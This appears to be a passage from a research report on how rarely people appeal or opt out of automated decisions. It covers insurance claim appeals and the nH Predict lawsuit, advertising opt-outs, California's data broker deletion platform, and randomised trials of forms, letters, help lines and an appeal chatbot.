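Few patients take denied insurance claims to external review. According to KFF, HealthCare.gov patients took at least 5,881 cases to external review in 2024, which was 4% of the denials that insurers had upheld on appeal and about one for every 14,500 denials overall. Only certain kinds of claim qualify, so uptake among eligible patients was probably higher than 4%. Many people do not know that they have a right to external review.

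In Medicare Advantage, insurers fully upheld about 19% of the denials that people appealed in 2024, or roughly 91,000 cases. If those patients had needed to request independent review, and only 4% had done so, reviewers would have received about 3,600 cases instead.

Automatic review may also help people whose cases never reach an outside reviewer. The inspector general of the US health department has suggested that insurers look more carefully at a first appeal when they know that an outsider will check any refusal. According to KFF, this may help explain why Medicare Advantage has a higher overturn rate than the other two markets. The explanation is plausible, but the markets also differ in their patients and in the services that need approval, and the rule was not randomly assigned.

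The rule applies only after someone has made a first appeal, so it had no effect on the 88.5% of denials that nobody challenged.

The federal data do not show how often external reviewers side with HealthCare.gov patients, because the government withholds small counts and too many of these are small. KFF describes a study of four states that publish such decisions. External reviewers there overturned almost half of all the denials they reviewed, and 30% of denials for cancer genetic tests, the study's focus. Patients who continue after losing once may have unusually strong cases, but the result still suggests that an insurer's second refusal is weak evidence that the first was right.

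### How far algorithms are involved

KFF notes that health insurers use their own automated systems to process claims and that the public knows little about these systems. Software could reject a duplicate claim without human involvement, while a dispute about medical necessity is more likely to reach a clinician. The published reasons for denial don't show whether a person was involved.

A bill before Congress would require Medicare Advantage insurers to report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI. For now, the 11.5% appeal rate describes a system in which algorithms play some part, and the rate might be higher or lower for the decisions they influence most. The traditional Medicare figures are from 2022, before the government began testing AI for prior authorisation in six states in January 2026.

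People may also have trouble contesting an algorithm's role in a decision because they do not know it had one. An insurance appeal is about whether the patient should receive the treatment, so it can succeed without anyone discovering how the insurer made its original decision. The insurer can then use the same process on the next patient.

### The nH Predict litigation

The most prominent American dispute about an algorithm's role in denying care concerns nH Predict, a program made by naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary. It compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates how much post-acute care (nursing or rehabilitation after a serious illness or injury) the patient will need. Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that the company used the program in place of doctors to end coverage.

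Gene Lokken, whose estate is the lead plaintiff in the UnitedHealth lawsuit, broke a leg and an ankle in 2022 at age 91. UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*).

The widely quoted "90% error rate" for nH Predict comes from the plaintiffs' allegation that patients win about 90% of appeals against these denials. According to Potter, the complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both figures are right, 10,000 denials lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Those 20 appeals are far too selective a sample to establish an error rate for the program.

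No court has decided whether nH Predict denied anyone care. In the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining two concern the insurance contract. UnitedHealth's documents state that its clinical staff and physicians make coverage decisions, and the plaintiffs argue that the company broke this promise.

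According to the ruling, patients normally have to complete four levels of appeal before they can sue over Medicare benefits. They first go to an independent review organisation, then ask the same organisation to reconsider, then go before an administrative law judge, and finally go to the Medicare Appeals Council. None of the plaintiffs had completed all four levels.

Tunheim let them sue anyway, partly because of two allegations that he had to accept as true at that stage. One is that UnitedHealth issues a new denial whenever a patient wins an appeal, so patients have to keep appealing until they give up. The other is that it pays the few claims that get close to the final level of appeal, which prevents those claims from reaching a court.

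If the first allegation is correct, the overturn rate could be high even if patients eventually lost, because someone who won three appeals in a row and gave up after the fourth denial would count as three successes. Even a lasting win may come too late, because a patient whose coverage ends has to pay for care or go without it during the appeal. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota noted that many of the plaintiffs had paid for care, while others had received none.

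UnitedHealth rejects the central accusation. According to the 2025 ruling, the company denied any use of nH Predict. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives a fuller account, in which care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, use the program's estimates to plan a patient's discharge from a nursing facility. They can approve care but cannot deny it. Only physicians can issue a denial, and the company says they do so without relying on nH Predict. About 2,000 coordinators and 122 physicians do this work.

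By the company's own account, coordinators also use the program to help decide when to check whether a patient still needs to be in the facility, although they choose the final date. An earlier check lets the insurer end coverage sooner. The program could therefore affect how long people receive care even if a physician signed every denial, but the litigation has not established that this happened.

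In March 2026, magistrate judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to replace physicians' decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) postpones deciding whether the program made coverage decisions. The company does not have to disclose the source code. But it must identify the physicians and coordinators involved in denials for 300 potential members of the class action, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*.

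The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This suggests the algorithm may have increased denials, but naviHealth also brought new staff and procedures, so the algorithm's effect can't be separated from theirs.

An answer is at least a year away. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) set 31 December 2026 as the deadline for asking the court to certify the case as a class action, and said the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may now be later, because in September Elkins extended one deadline and asked both sides to propose changes to the others (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). Potter reports that Humana faces a similar suit over nH Predict, and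 that Cigna faces one over a different system, which allegedly let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches at about one per second.

### Appeals against online platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act applies some of the same ideas to decisions by online platforms, such as removing a post or suspending an account. Platforms, except those run by the smallest companies, must let users complain for free for at least six months after a decision. They cannot decide these complaints solely by automated means. A user who loses can take the dispute to a certified out-of-court body but must choose to do so, as patients insured through HealthCare.gov must. The body's decision does not bind the platform.

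The law deals with automation more directly than the American reporting rules do. A platform must tell the affected user whether it used automation to make the decision. It must also publish the number of complaints, the number of decisions it reversed, and indicators of how accurate its automated moderation is. CMS's figures on health insurers include no comparable indicators of accuracy.

Overturn rates on platforms have the same selection problem as those in health insurance, but its size may differ. Someone whose post is removed can often appeal in a few clicks, while a medical appeal may require records and a letter from a doctor. An easier procedure should attract more people with weak cases, including spammers. A platform could therefore have a lower overturn rate than a health insurer even if its original decisions were no more accurate.

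## Records of opt-outs: how many people leave an automated process

Opting out usually takes less work than appealing because people don't have to argue a case, so one might expect more people to do it. The best records come from online advertising and data brokers, which differ considerably from lending and hiring. Algorithms choose the ads people see, but the people opting out haven't been refused anything, and they rarely learn what difference it made.

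### AdChoices

In 2010, the American advertising industry launched AdChoices, which lets people opt out of behavioural advertising, where companies use someone's browsing history to choose ads for them. Clicking a small icon on the ads leads to a website with the opt-out. People who opt out still see ads, but companies in the scheme should stop targeting them in this way.

Johnson, Shriver and Du (2020), in *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising*, used transaction records from an ad exchange to measure how much people use AdChoices. An ad exchange auctions the advertising space on a web page as the page loads. AdChoices stores an opt-out as a cookie, a small file in the person's browser, so an exchange can tell which ads go to people who have opted out. The records therefore measure actual opt-outs rather than survey answers.

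Only 0.23% of American ad impressions (single showings of an ad) came from users who had opted out. The evidence was broadly similar in Canada and the European Union, where the industry introduced its AdChoices opt-out program later.

Survey responses differ sharply from opt-out records. In a 2010 study by McDonald and colleagues, over 60% of more than 300 participants saw behavioural advertising as invasive, according to *AdChoices Compliance with Online Behavioral Advertising Notice and Choice Requirements*. But calling something invasive takes no effort, and a person can dislike tracking without thinking it worth visiting an opt-out page.

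The 0.23% is a share of impressions, which may differ from the share of people. Suppose five users in 1,000 have opted out and each sees half as many ads as everyone else. They make up 0.5% of the users but 0.25% of the impressions.

The records also miss some people who tried to avoid targeting. The BBB Accountability Program, which handles complaints about this kind of advertising, warns that an opt-out usually covers one browser and disappears when the user deletes their cookies. People who clear their cookies to protect their privacy can cancel their own opt-out. Browsers that block other companies' cookies, as Safari does by default, may not save the opt-out at all. People who block ads entirely generate few or no impressions, although they may be the people who dislike targeting most.

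For these reasons, 0.23% probably underestimates the share of people who have ever tried to opt out. But even if the records missed nine out of ten of these people, the true share would be only about 2%.

Johnson and colleagues found that people who opted out tended to be more technologically sophisticated. This could mean that the procedure was too obscure or awkward for others, or that people who understand tracking object to it more. Opt-out rates were also higher in cities with older and wealthier populations, though the people who opted out there may not have been older or wealthier themselves.

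Ads shown to people who had opted out earned 52% less than comparable ads shown to people who allowed targeting. Johnson and colleagues estimated that the exchange and the websites carrying the ads lost about $8.58 in ad spending per American who opted out. At an opt-out rate of 0.23%, the 52% price gap costs the industry about 0.12% of its potential revenue. If 20% of impressions came from people who had opted out and the gap stayed the same, the loss would be about 10%. The industry runs the opt-out scheme, so it has a financial reason not to promote it heavily. The Markup (2021) told readers they might never have heard of the option, although it had existed for a decade.

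Google once published a much higher figure for its own opt-out page, which also let users edit the interests Google had assigned to them. A Google lawyer, Pablo Chavez, reported that for every user who opted out, about four changed their interests and stayed in, and about ten did nothing. That is one opt-out in 15 users, or 7%, roughly 30 times the AdChoices figure. Much of the difference is probably because Chavez seems to have counted only people who had already found the page.

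Chavez concluded that people become more comfortable with data collection when they feel in control of it. That may be true of the four people who edited their interests, but the ten who did nothing could have been content, confused or in a hurry.

### One setting for every website

A browser setting can replace a separate visit to an opt-out page. Do Not Track, an early setting of this kind, sent every website a request not to track the user. According to AdExchanger, Mozilla reported in about 2012 that 8.6% of people using its Firefox browser on a computer and 19% of those using it on a phone had turned the setting on. The lower figure is about 37 times the AdChoices rate, even though websites were free to ignore the request.

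The gap probably exists partly because a lasting setting is easier to use than a cookie that disappears. But one figure counts users and the other counts impressions. Firefox users were also an unusual group. AdExchanger notes that their most popular add-on was an ad blocker with 13.3 million daily users in March 2012, compared with 5 million for a similar add-on on Chrome, which had more users overall. Neither Microsoft nor Apple disclosed how many people had switched on Do Not Track in their browsers.

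California gives legal force to a newer kind of browser signal. Under the *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026) from CalPrivacy, the state privacy agency formerly called the CPPA, a business that sells or shares personal data must treat a signal such as Global Privacy Control as a valid opt-out for that browser and any profile linked to it. The business can't demand more information first. If the signal conflicts with a setting in which the user allowed the business to sell their data, the business must follow the signal but may point out the conflict. CalPrivacy (2026) opened a formal comment period on the proposal on 4 December 2026.

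A count of these signals would be a poor estimate of how many people opt out. Someone with a phone and a laptop can send the signal from both, and a family that shares one computer may send it from a single browser. If a browser turned the signal on by default, the count would also include users who had made no choice.

### California's deletion platform

California has also made it easier to deal with data brokers, companies that collect and sell information about people who never gave it to them directly. Its Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) opened on 1 January 2026. According to CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026), a person can tell every registered broker, in one request, to delete their data and stop selling it, with some exemptions. Brokers must also delete any data they collect on that person later. DROP lets people opt out of a use of their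 data but not out of any particular automated decision, so using it would not reverse a loan refusal.

Before DROP, people had to contact each broker separately, and few did. Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* (2026) examined the brokers' reports for 2024. Of about 570 registered brokers, 145 received no deletion requests and another 130 received fewer than 100.

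One company, Cuebiq, reported 26 million requests, equal to two-thirds of California's population. It attributed the number to people's advertising choices and to requests passed on by its business partners. The total for all brokers would therefore suggest that requests were widespread, although nearly half of the brokers received almost none.

A DROP request takes an average of eight minutes, according to PPC Land (2026), which covers online advertising. At eight minutes each, separate requests to 570 brokers would take 76 hours. About 98% of people who try to prove that they live in California succeed. Users rated DROP 4.26 out of 5 on average in its first eight weeks.

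More than 242,000 people had signed up for DROP by 27 February, far exceeding CalPrivacy's expectations (White, *CalPrivacy unpacks DROP updates on consumer participation, upcoming enforcement*, 2026). The total had passed 300,000 by early June (CalPrivacy, *Privacy Momentum Builds*, 2026), 500,000 by late August (MLex, *Over 500,000 Californians seek to delete personal information from data brokers*, 2026) and 550,000 by the beginning of October (CalPrivacy, *DROP FAQ*, 2026). The latest count is more than 600,000 (Smalley, *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure*, 2026).

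The table compares these totals with California's population of about 39 million. The daily rates are approximate because most of the totals are round numbers.

| Date in 2026 | Sign-ups | Share of residents | New sign-ups per day since the previous count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February | 242,000 | 0.6% | 4,200 | White |
| 2 June | 300,000 | 0.8% | 600 | CalPrivacy |
| 10 July | 325,000 | 0.8% | 700 | CalPrivacy |
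| 25 August | 500,000 | 1.3% | 3,800 | MLex |
| Early October | 550,000 | 1.4% | 1,400 | CalPrivacy |
| 24 November | 600,000 | 1.5% | 900 | Smalley |

The population includes children and people who never go online. Drew Liebert, a member of the agency's board, put the number of internet users in California at about 35 million. Using that number instead of the population would raise the latest share to 1.7%.

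Sign-ups came in two bursts, one at the launch and one around 1 August, when brokers had to start processing requests. Growth was slowest in the spring, although the agency had planned to add radio, print, outdoor and television advertising from March. Growth might have been even slower without the ads. The agency's marketing and outreach contract was worth $7.9 million, or about $24 for each person who had signed up by early July, but many of those people would have signed up anyway.

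The 1.5% figure is high compared with earlier deletion requests, but low for a free service that takes eight minutes, which about 98% of Californians have not used. A broker that received fewer than 100 deletion requests in 2024 now has to process more than 600,000. Much of the increase comes from DROP's design, since users don't have to know that a broker exists to send it a request.

Even people who sign up tend to leave out details they would have to look up. By late February, 94% of requests included a phone number and 91% an email address, which most people know by heart. Only 24% included a vehicle identification number, 10% a phone's advertising identifier and 3% an identifier for a connected television. These details help brokers find a person's records. Some people have no car, and some phones disable the advertising identifier automatically, so effort explains only part of the difference.

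By early October, 99% of DROP users had at least one broker report deleting their data, and 70% had 100 or more brokers report doing so.

By late November, users had averaged more than 200 deletions each, or roughly 30% of the 650 or so brokers. The other brokers may have found no matching record, or the law may allow them to keep the data. If several people share an identifier, a broker stops selling the data but may keep it. Some requests are still pending.

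Brokers report their own deletion counts. In *The Fine Print*, a series on the blog of the privacy-app company Sirveil, Tobin (2026) points out that a broker can correctly report a deletion while keeping exempt data and backup copies. Tobin suggests that CalPrivacy publish the number of requests with each outcome, including those still pending. This would show how often a request fails because the broker can't find the person.

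### Opt-outs closer to decisions about individuals

Some opt-outs apply to systems that judge or identify a particular person, or that decide what they see. Each needs its own denominator.

Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling. The share of viewing time spent on that version would be more informative than the share of users who have ever switched to it. If an app returns to the personalised feed whenever it opens, for instance, many users could have switched at some point while nearly everyone still spends their time on that feed.

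Timing matters more when people opt out of having their data used to train AI models. If the setting covers only future training, someone who changes it on the first day is better protected than someone who changes it after two years, but both add one to a simple count of opt-outs.

At an airport that lets travellers decline face recognition, the opt-out rate should be the share who refused among those who reached a camera and could have refused. These travellers may have only a few seconds to notice a sign, with a queue behind them, so a low opt-out rate would be weaker evidence of consent than a low rate on a website that people can read at home.

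Job applicants who can ask for a human alternative to a hiring tool may fear that asking will count against them, so an employer could receive no requests even if many applicants distrusted the tool. The employer's records would be more useful if they also showed whether applicants who asked for the alternative got interviews as often as similar applicants who did not.

California's rules on significant automated decisions may eventually produce records of opt-outs, but there can't be a full year of data under them before 2028. Anyone counting requests would need to count opt-outs separately from appeals, which some businesses will offer instead.

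### When doing nothing means no tracking

In all the opt-outs counted so far, people stay in the process unless they act. Apple reversed this default for tracking on iPhones in April 2021. An app must now get permission before tracking someone across other companies' apps and websites, and without it the app can't read the phone's advertising identifier.

In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 10 would take the trouble to stop tracking, five would take the trouble to allow it, and 85 would do nothing. Whether those 85 were tracked would depend on the default.

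| What happens to people who do nothing | People tracked | People not tracked |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | 90 | 10 |
| No tracking | 5 | 95 |

The share of people not tracked rises from 10% to 95%, although nobody's preferences have changed. Anyone who cites the first row as proof that people accept tracking, or the second as proof that they reject it, is treating the 85 people who did nothing as if they had made a choice.

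Apple's prompt changes the default and also shows a question to people who would never have opened a settings page. Many of the 85 would answer it. A refusal at the prompt is better evidence of a preference than silence, although the answer may depend on the wording and on what the person was trying to do when the question appeared. The difference between Apple's refusal rate and the AdChoices opt-out rate would combine the effects of the default and the question. Separating them requires experiments that change one at a time.

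### Three explanations for a low count

In the early years of AdChoices, Digiday's *Targeted Ad Opt-Outs Not Slowing Digital Industry* discussed what a good opt-out rate would be. A very low rate might mean that people hadn't noticed the icon, while a very high rate might mean that they hated tracking. The article concluded that the small number of opt-outs suggested either that most people were unaware of the data collection or that they didn't mind it. A third possibility is that opting out took too much effort.

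The next table describes three invented populations of 1,000 people. In each, about 15 people opt out, so their logs would be identical.

| Main reason for low use | Know about the option | Want to leave, among those who know | Finish, among those who want to leave | Opt out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | 90% | 2% | 85% | 15 |
| Ignorance | 3% | 60% | 85% | 15 |
| Effort | 90% | 60% | 2.8% | 15 |

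If a publicity campaign told everyone about the option, and the newly informed people behaved like those who already knew, the number opting out would rise to 510 in the second population but only to 17 in the other two. If the form were instead made so simple that everyone who wanted to leave finished it, the number would rise to 540 in the third population but only to 18 in the others. So an agency that misread its log could spend its whole budget on the wrong remedy.

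People with a stake in the matter favour different explanations for why people don't opt out. Jason Bier, general counsel of the data broker Adstra, told Bloomberg Government that regulators misunderstand "what consumers really want", which amounts to saying that consumers don't care. CalPrivacy has advertised DROP in laundromats, airports and farmers' markets, which makes sense if people don't know about it.

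The August burst of sign-ups gives some support to CalPrivacy's view. The form already took less than ten minutes in June, so sign-ups probably didn't jump because it had become easier. Many of the 175,000 people who joined between 10 July and 25 August had probably not heard of DROP before, or had been waiting for brokers to start deleting data. But they were fewer than one in 200 Californians, and the rest may be less interested.

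An industry survey seems to be evidence against ignorance as the reason people don't opt out through AdChoices. In the Digital Advertising Alliance's *AdChoices Consumer Awareness and Attitudes Survey* (2026), 85% of 1,003 American adults said they recognised the icon, including 52% who recognised it "a great deal". However, people may recognise the icon without knowing that it leads to an opt-out, and the survey took place years after Johnson and colleagues published their results.

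More detailed logs would help with one of the three explanations. If a company recorded how many people opened the opt-out page and how many left at each step, it could see where effort was driving people away. It still couldn't distinguish people who had never heard of the page from people who had no interest in opening it, because neither group would appear in the log.

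## Field trials that change the effort, the notice or the default

A randomised trial can show better than an opt-out log whether people fail to act because they don't care, don't know they can, or find it too much effort. Researchers change one thing, such as the length of a form, and keep everything else the same. If more people apply with the shorter form, the longer one was deterring some of them.

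In *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net* (2025), Herd and Moynihan divide the burden of dealing with public services into three kinds of cost. Learning costs come from finding out that a service exists and what it requires. Compliance costs are the time and effort spent on paperwork and other demands. Psychological costs are people's emotional responses to dealing with the service. A refused loan applicant faces a learning cost when she tries to work out what "Excessive obligations in relation to income" means for her, and a compliance cost when she collects bank statements for an appeal. Discussing her debts with a loan officer may carry a psychological cost.

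The trials below measure opt-outs, benefit claims and appeals. None of them tests recourse in the strict sense.

### Hiding an option behind a click

In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) tested cookie banners, the pop-ups that ask website visitors for permission to track them. They recruited American adults through Prolific, an online service for finding research participants, and analysed the choices of 563 people. Each participant installed a browser extension that displayed the researchers' own banners. Participants visited 20 assigned websites and then browsed as usual for a week. Where it could, the extension passed each choice on to the website's own consent form, so the choices had real consequences.

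Whenever a participant reached a new site, the extension picked one of six banners at random. The neutral banner had buttons for accepting all cookies, rejecting all non-essential cookies and opening the settings. One version left out the "reject all" button and another left out "accept all", so anyone who wanted the missing option had to go through the settings. The remaining versions changed only the order or colour of the buttons. Participants could also close any banner with an X. This left the website's usual practice in place, which in the United States is normally to track visitors.

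The table shows choices during the week of ordinary browsing. The figures for each design are the averages for the neutral banner plus the design's estimated effect. The remaining participants accepted only some kinds of cookie.

| Banner | Accept all | Reject all | Close without choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 61% | 14% | 22% |
| "Reject all" hidden | 66% | 5% | 24% |
| "Accept all" hidden | 18% | 23% | 52% |

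Hiding "reject all" reduced rejections by 9.4 percentage points, or about two-thirds. On the assigned websites, it reduced them by 17.8 points, from 24% to about 6%. Going through the settings took only about four seconds longer than clicking a button on the main banner.

Hiding "accept all" reduced acceptance by about 70%, so the extra click deterred people who wanted to accept tracking about as much as people who wanted to reject it. A low rejection rate on a banner that hides the reject button is therefore poor evidence that people don't mind tracking.

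Changing the order or colour of the buttons changed the acceptance rate by less than four percentage points. Seeing banners more often did not significantly change people's choices.

Without the button, some people may also not have realised that they could reject everything in the settings, because the banner showed only "accept all" and "cookie settings". A line on the banner explaining this would help to separate the effect of not knowing from the effect of the extra click.

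### Closing the banner

During ordinary browsing, participants closed the neutral banner without making a choice 22% of the time, compared with 8% on the assigned websites. They also closed banners more often as the study went on. In a survey at the end, 52% thought closing a banner meant rejecting cookies, and 22% thought it meant accepting them.

Many people who closed a banner had therefore meant to refuse. Across all the banners, participants explicitly rejected all cookies about 16% of the time. Farronato and colleagues counted each closure according to what the participant believed it did and estimated that about 30% of choices were intended as rejections, so a log of explicit rejections would have missed nearly half of them.

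The trial did not randomise the default. It shows that the default would determine about a fifth of choices on a neutral banner, but not how people would respond if they knew the default had changed.

People who let researchers record their browsing may mind tracking less than the general public does, so 61% could be too high an estimate of how many Americans would accept cookies. The comparison between banners is more reliable because the same people saw all the designs.

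### The value of a single choice

Farronato and colleagues also estimated what different policies would be worth to users. They fitted a model in which each person weighs the value of accepting or rejecting cookies against the effort of doing so. The model divides people into three groups: 45% generally want to accept, 18% strongly prefer to reject, and 37% are more selective. They converted these preferences into dollars using participants' incomes and the time it takes to open the settings.

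| Policy | Average value per week | Value to people who prefer to reject |
|---|---|---|
| "Reject all" hidden, closing means accepting (common in the US) | $2.03 | −$2.63 |
| Neutral banner, closing means rejecting (the EU norm) | $2.58 | $0.91 |
| Neutral banner, closing means accepting | $2.65 | −$0.12 |
| The same, and everyone knows what closing does | $2.89 | $0.60 |
| One choice for the whole browser | $6.63 | $5.03 |

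Only the differences between the rows are meaningful. A single browser-level choice is worth about $3.70 a week more than the best banner and $4.60 more than the common American design. Changing what happens when people close a neutral banner makes a difference of only 7 cents on average, but people who prefer to reject are about a dollar better off if closing means rejecting.

Most of the gain from a browser-level choice is saved time. Participants spent 7.34 seconds on each neutral banner and visited 53 websites a week. If every site had a banner, that would come to about six and a half minutes a week, worth $3.90 at the average American wage of $36 an hour. In the model, even forcing everyone to accept all cookies would be better than the best banner, because it would spare them the interruptions. American users would save less than this because not every site currently shows them a banner.

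The estimate also assumes that everyone makes the browser-level choice and that nobody manipulates it. A setting that people had to find could have the same low uptake as other opt-outs. In the final survey, 62% of participants said they would prefer a browser-level tool and 13% preferred to choose site by site. *Designing Consent* (Lin, 2026), a later version of the paper, reports similar attitudes in a separate American sample and a European one. These answers show that people like the idea, but not that they would switch the setting on.

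### Unclaimed tax credits

A tracking choice is worth very little to most people. Trials of unclaimed benefits show what happens when the reward is hundreds of dollars.

The earned income tax credit is a payment to low-paid American workers through the tax system. For *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits*, Bhargava and Manoli (2015) worked with the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, to contact 35,050 people in California. They had all filed a tax return for 2009 and appeared to be eligible, but had not claimed the credit or responded to a first reminder. In November 2010, the agency sent them another notice with a worksheet and a stamped envelope. To claim the money, they had to complete, sign and return the worksheet. Those who did received $511 on average.

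The researchers randomly varied the contents of the mailing.

| Mailing | Share who claimed |
|---|---|
| Dense two-sided notice and longer worksheet | 14% |
| Simple one-sided notice and shorter worksheet | 23% |
| Simple mailing with the maximum possible payment in the headline | 31% |

The dense notice alone lowered the response rate by 6 percentage points, and the longer worksheet lowered it by 4. Tax records already showed that the recipients met the conditions covered by the worksheet's extra questions, so those questions didn't screen anyone out.

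A separate online survey of 2,800 people helps to explain the result. People shown the dense notice said they read it less carefully, and were 18 percentage points less likely to answer a comprehension question correctly. Those shown the longer worksheet thought they were less likely to be eligible. Neither document significantly changed how much people would pay someone to fill in the form. Simplification therefore seems to have worked mainly by making it easier to learn what they could claim, although a shorter form also saves a little paperwork.

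Showing a possible payment raised the response by about 8 points, but larger sums did not work better. Among people with dependants, showing $3,043 raised the response by 13 points, compared with 4 points for $5,028 and 6 points for $5,657. These figures were the most a recipient could get, so the largest may have seemed less believable.

Telling people that the worksheet would take less than 10 minutes, or less than 60, did not help, and neither did assuring them that they would not be penalized for honest mistakes. A one-page flyer explaining the credit was accurate but gave people more to read, and it reduced the response by nearly 4 points.

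Bhargava and Manoli tested two headlines meant to reduce stigma. One presented the credit as something people had earned through work, which made no detectable difference. The other stated that four out of five people claim their refund, and it lowered the response by 4 points. They conclude that stigma was not an important obstacle. This may apply only to claims that people can make privately by post.

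Simplification was especially helpful to low earners among people with dependants, and to women among single filers. Even so, 69% of the people who received the most effective version did not claim. Few people would turn down $500 in exchange for a signature, so indifference is a weak explanation for these results. But some may never have opened the letter, and everyone in the trial had already passed up two chances to claim. The first reminder, which went to a less selected group, had a 41% response rate.

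### Food benefits with and without help

People who receive even a simple letter still have to complete the application themselves. In *Take-Up and Targeting*, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019) tested how much difference personal help makes. They studied 31,888 people in Pennsylvania aged 60 or over who had public health insurance through Medicaid but no food benefits from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP). Their Medicaid enrolment suggested that they were probably eligible for SNAP.

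In 2016, a randomly chosen third received a letter about their likely eligibility, with a phone number for the state agency. Most of them also got a reminder postcard if they didn't call. Another third received an almost identical letter and postcard with a number for Benefits Data Trust, a non-profit. Its staff filled in the application over the phone, advised callers on documents and dealt with follow-up questions. They spent an average of 47 minutes on the phone with each caller who applied. The last third received nothing.

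The table gives the results after nine months for the main comparison, which leaves out some variants of the information letter.

| | No letter | Information only | Information and help |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10,630 | 5,314 | 10,629 |
| Called the number | – | 29% | 30% |
| Applied | 7.7% | 14.7% | 23.8% |
| Enrolled | 5.8% | 10.5% | 17.6% |

The two groups that received a letter called at nearly the same rate, so the gap in enrolment arose after the call. About 60% of callers who had help applied, compared with 31% of those who did not. The letter reduced the effort of learning about the programme, while the help mainly reduced the effort of applying. Callers must also have learned something from the help, since staff told them how much they were likely to receive.

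Finkelstein and Notowidigdo cite a similar result from a 2012 trial by Bettinger and colleagues on applications for student aid. Information alone had no detectable effect on whether students from low-income families went to college, but information combined with help on a streamlined application raised enrolment by 8 percentage points.

A letter offering help has less effect than the help itself, because people still have to respond. The American Bar Foundation (2022) summarises a later experiment in which tax-agency letters about free tax preparation only modestly increased the number of people who filed a return, though many of the new filers claimed credits.

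Reminders also raised enrolment in Pennsylvania. Among people who received the standard information letter, 11.2% enrolled when the researchers planned to send a postcard to those who didn't call, and 9.2% when no postcard was planned. The letter alone raised enrolment by 3.4 percentage points over the group that received nothing, and the postcard, which cost about 35 cents, added another 2 points.

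Information alone cost roughly $20 for each additional person who enrolled, and information with help cost $60. Adding help to the letter cost about $6 more per person contacted and raised enrolment by a further 7.1 percentage points, or about $85 for each extra enrollee. That is still small next to the benefits, which averaged about $1,300 a year for new enrollees.

The people who enrolled because of the letters were better off than those who enrolled without one. SNAP pays less to people with higher incomes, and enrollees' average monthly benefits were $146 in the group sent no letter, $115 in the group sent information and $101 in the group offered help. These averages imply that the additional enrollees received about $80 a month. The additional enrollees were healthier on average, and more likely to be white and to speak English as their main language. The 70% of people who never called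 seemed needier than those who did.

Simplifying the tax-credit mailing, by contrast, helped some of the poorest people in that trial the most. So making a process easier does not always favour the same groups. Phone help can reach only people who have read a letter and made a call, and those steps may be hardest for the people who need help most.

The state approved about three-quarters of applications in all three groups, so the help did not attract many applications that had little chance of approval. If appeals worked the same way, helping more people to appeal would not greatly reduce the success rate. But staff at Benefits Data Trust could check the eligibility rules with each caller, and the outcome of an appeal may be harder to predict.

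### Trials of property tax appeals

The best trials of appeals concern property taxes. American homeowners can challenge the value that a local authority assigns to their home, and a lower value means a lower tax bill. In Texas, most of these appeals succeed and typically save a household hundreds of dollars a year. Authorities generally use statistical models to value homes in bulk, so a property tax appeal resembles contesting an automated decision more closely than a benefit claim does.

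Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner (2025), in *My Taxes Are Too Darn High*, found that the expected savings and the difficulty of filing affect whether households appeal. A 2020 version of the paper reported that political affiliation played only a minor role. In a more recent trial, *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*, a step-by-step guide mailed to homeowners raised the filing rate by about 5 percentage points, according to an online summary.

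The kind of information also matters. In another experiment, Holz, Perez-Truglia and Zentner (2025, *Does Tax Avoidance Trickle Down?*) found that telling homeowners how much they could expect to gain from appealing affected their decisions. Telling them how many comparable households appealed had no effect. Nor did telling them how often the richest 1% appealed, although it made them think the system was less fair. Similarly, in the tax-credit trial, putting a sum of money in the headline helped, but a statement about other people's behaviour did not.

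Psychological burdens may matter more for appeals than for posting a tax-credit form. *Racial Inequality in Property Tax Appeals* (Holz, Novgorodsky and Simon, 2024) used a survey experiment with Indiana homeowners and found that perceived discrimination and a lack of information both contribute to the gap in appeal rates between white and minority homeowners. Someone who expects unfair treatment has less reason to appeal, and a shorter form would not change that expectation.

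### AI tools that help people appeal

An AI chatbot could offer some of the help that Benefits Data Trust provided, at a much lower cost. *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI* (Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2026) reports what appears to be the only randomised trial so far of an AI tool for appeals, a chatbot for property tax appeals. The researchers recruited 645 households in Dallas County, Texas, and gave them all access to a website with instructions for filing an appeal and evidence about their own property. For half of the households, the website also included the chatbot.

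Of the households with the chatbot, 78% started a conversation. The chatbot raised the share that filed an appeal without a human agent from 41.4% to 50.5%. It appears from the logs and transcripts to have been most useful for questions of judgement, such as which nearby homes made the best comparison, and less useful for questions about procedure. Households with the chatbot spent an average of 17 minutes on the website, compared with 12 minutes for the others. The chatbot made people more likely to file even though it increased the time they spent, so time was probably not the main obstacle.

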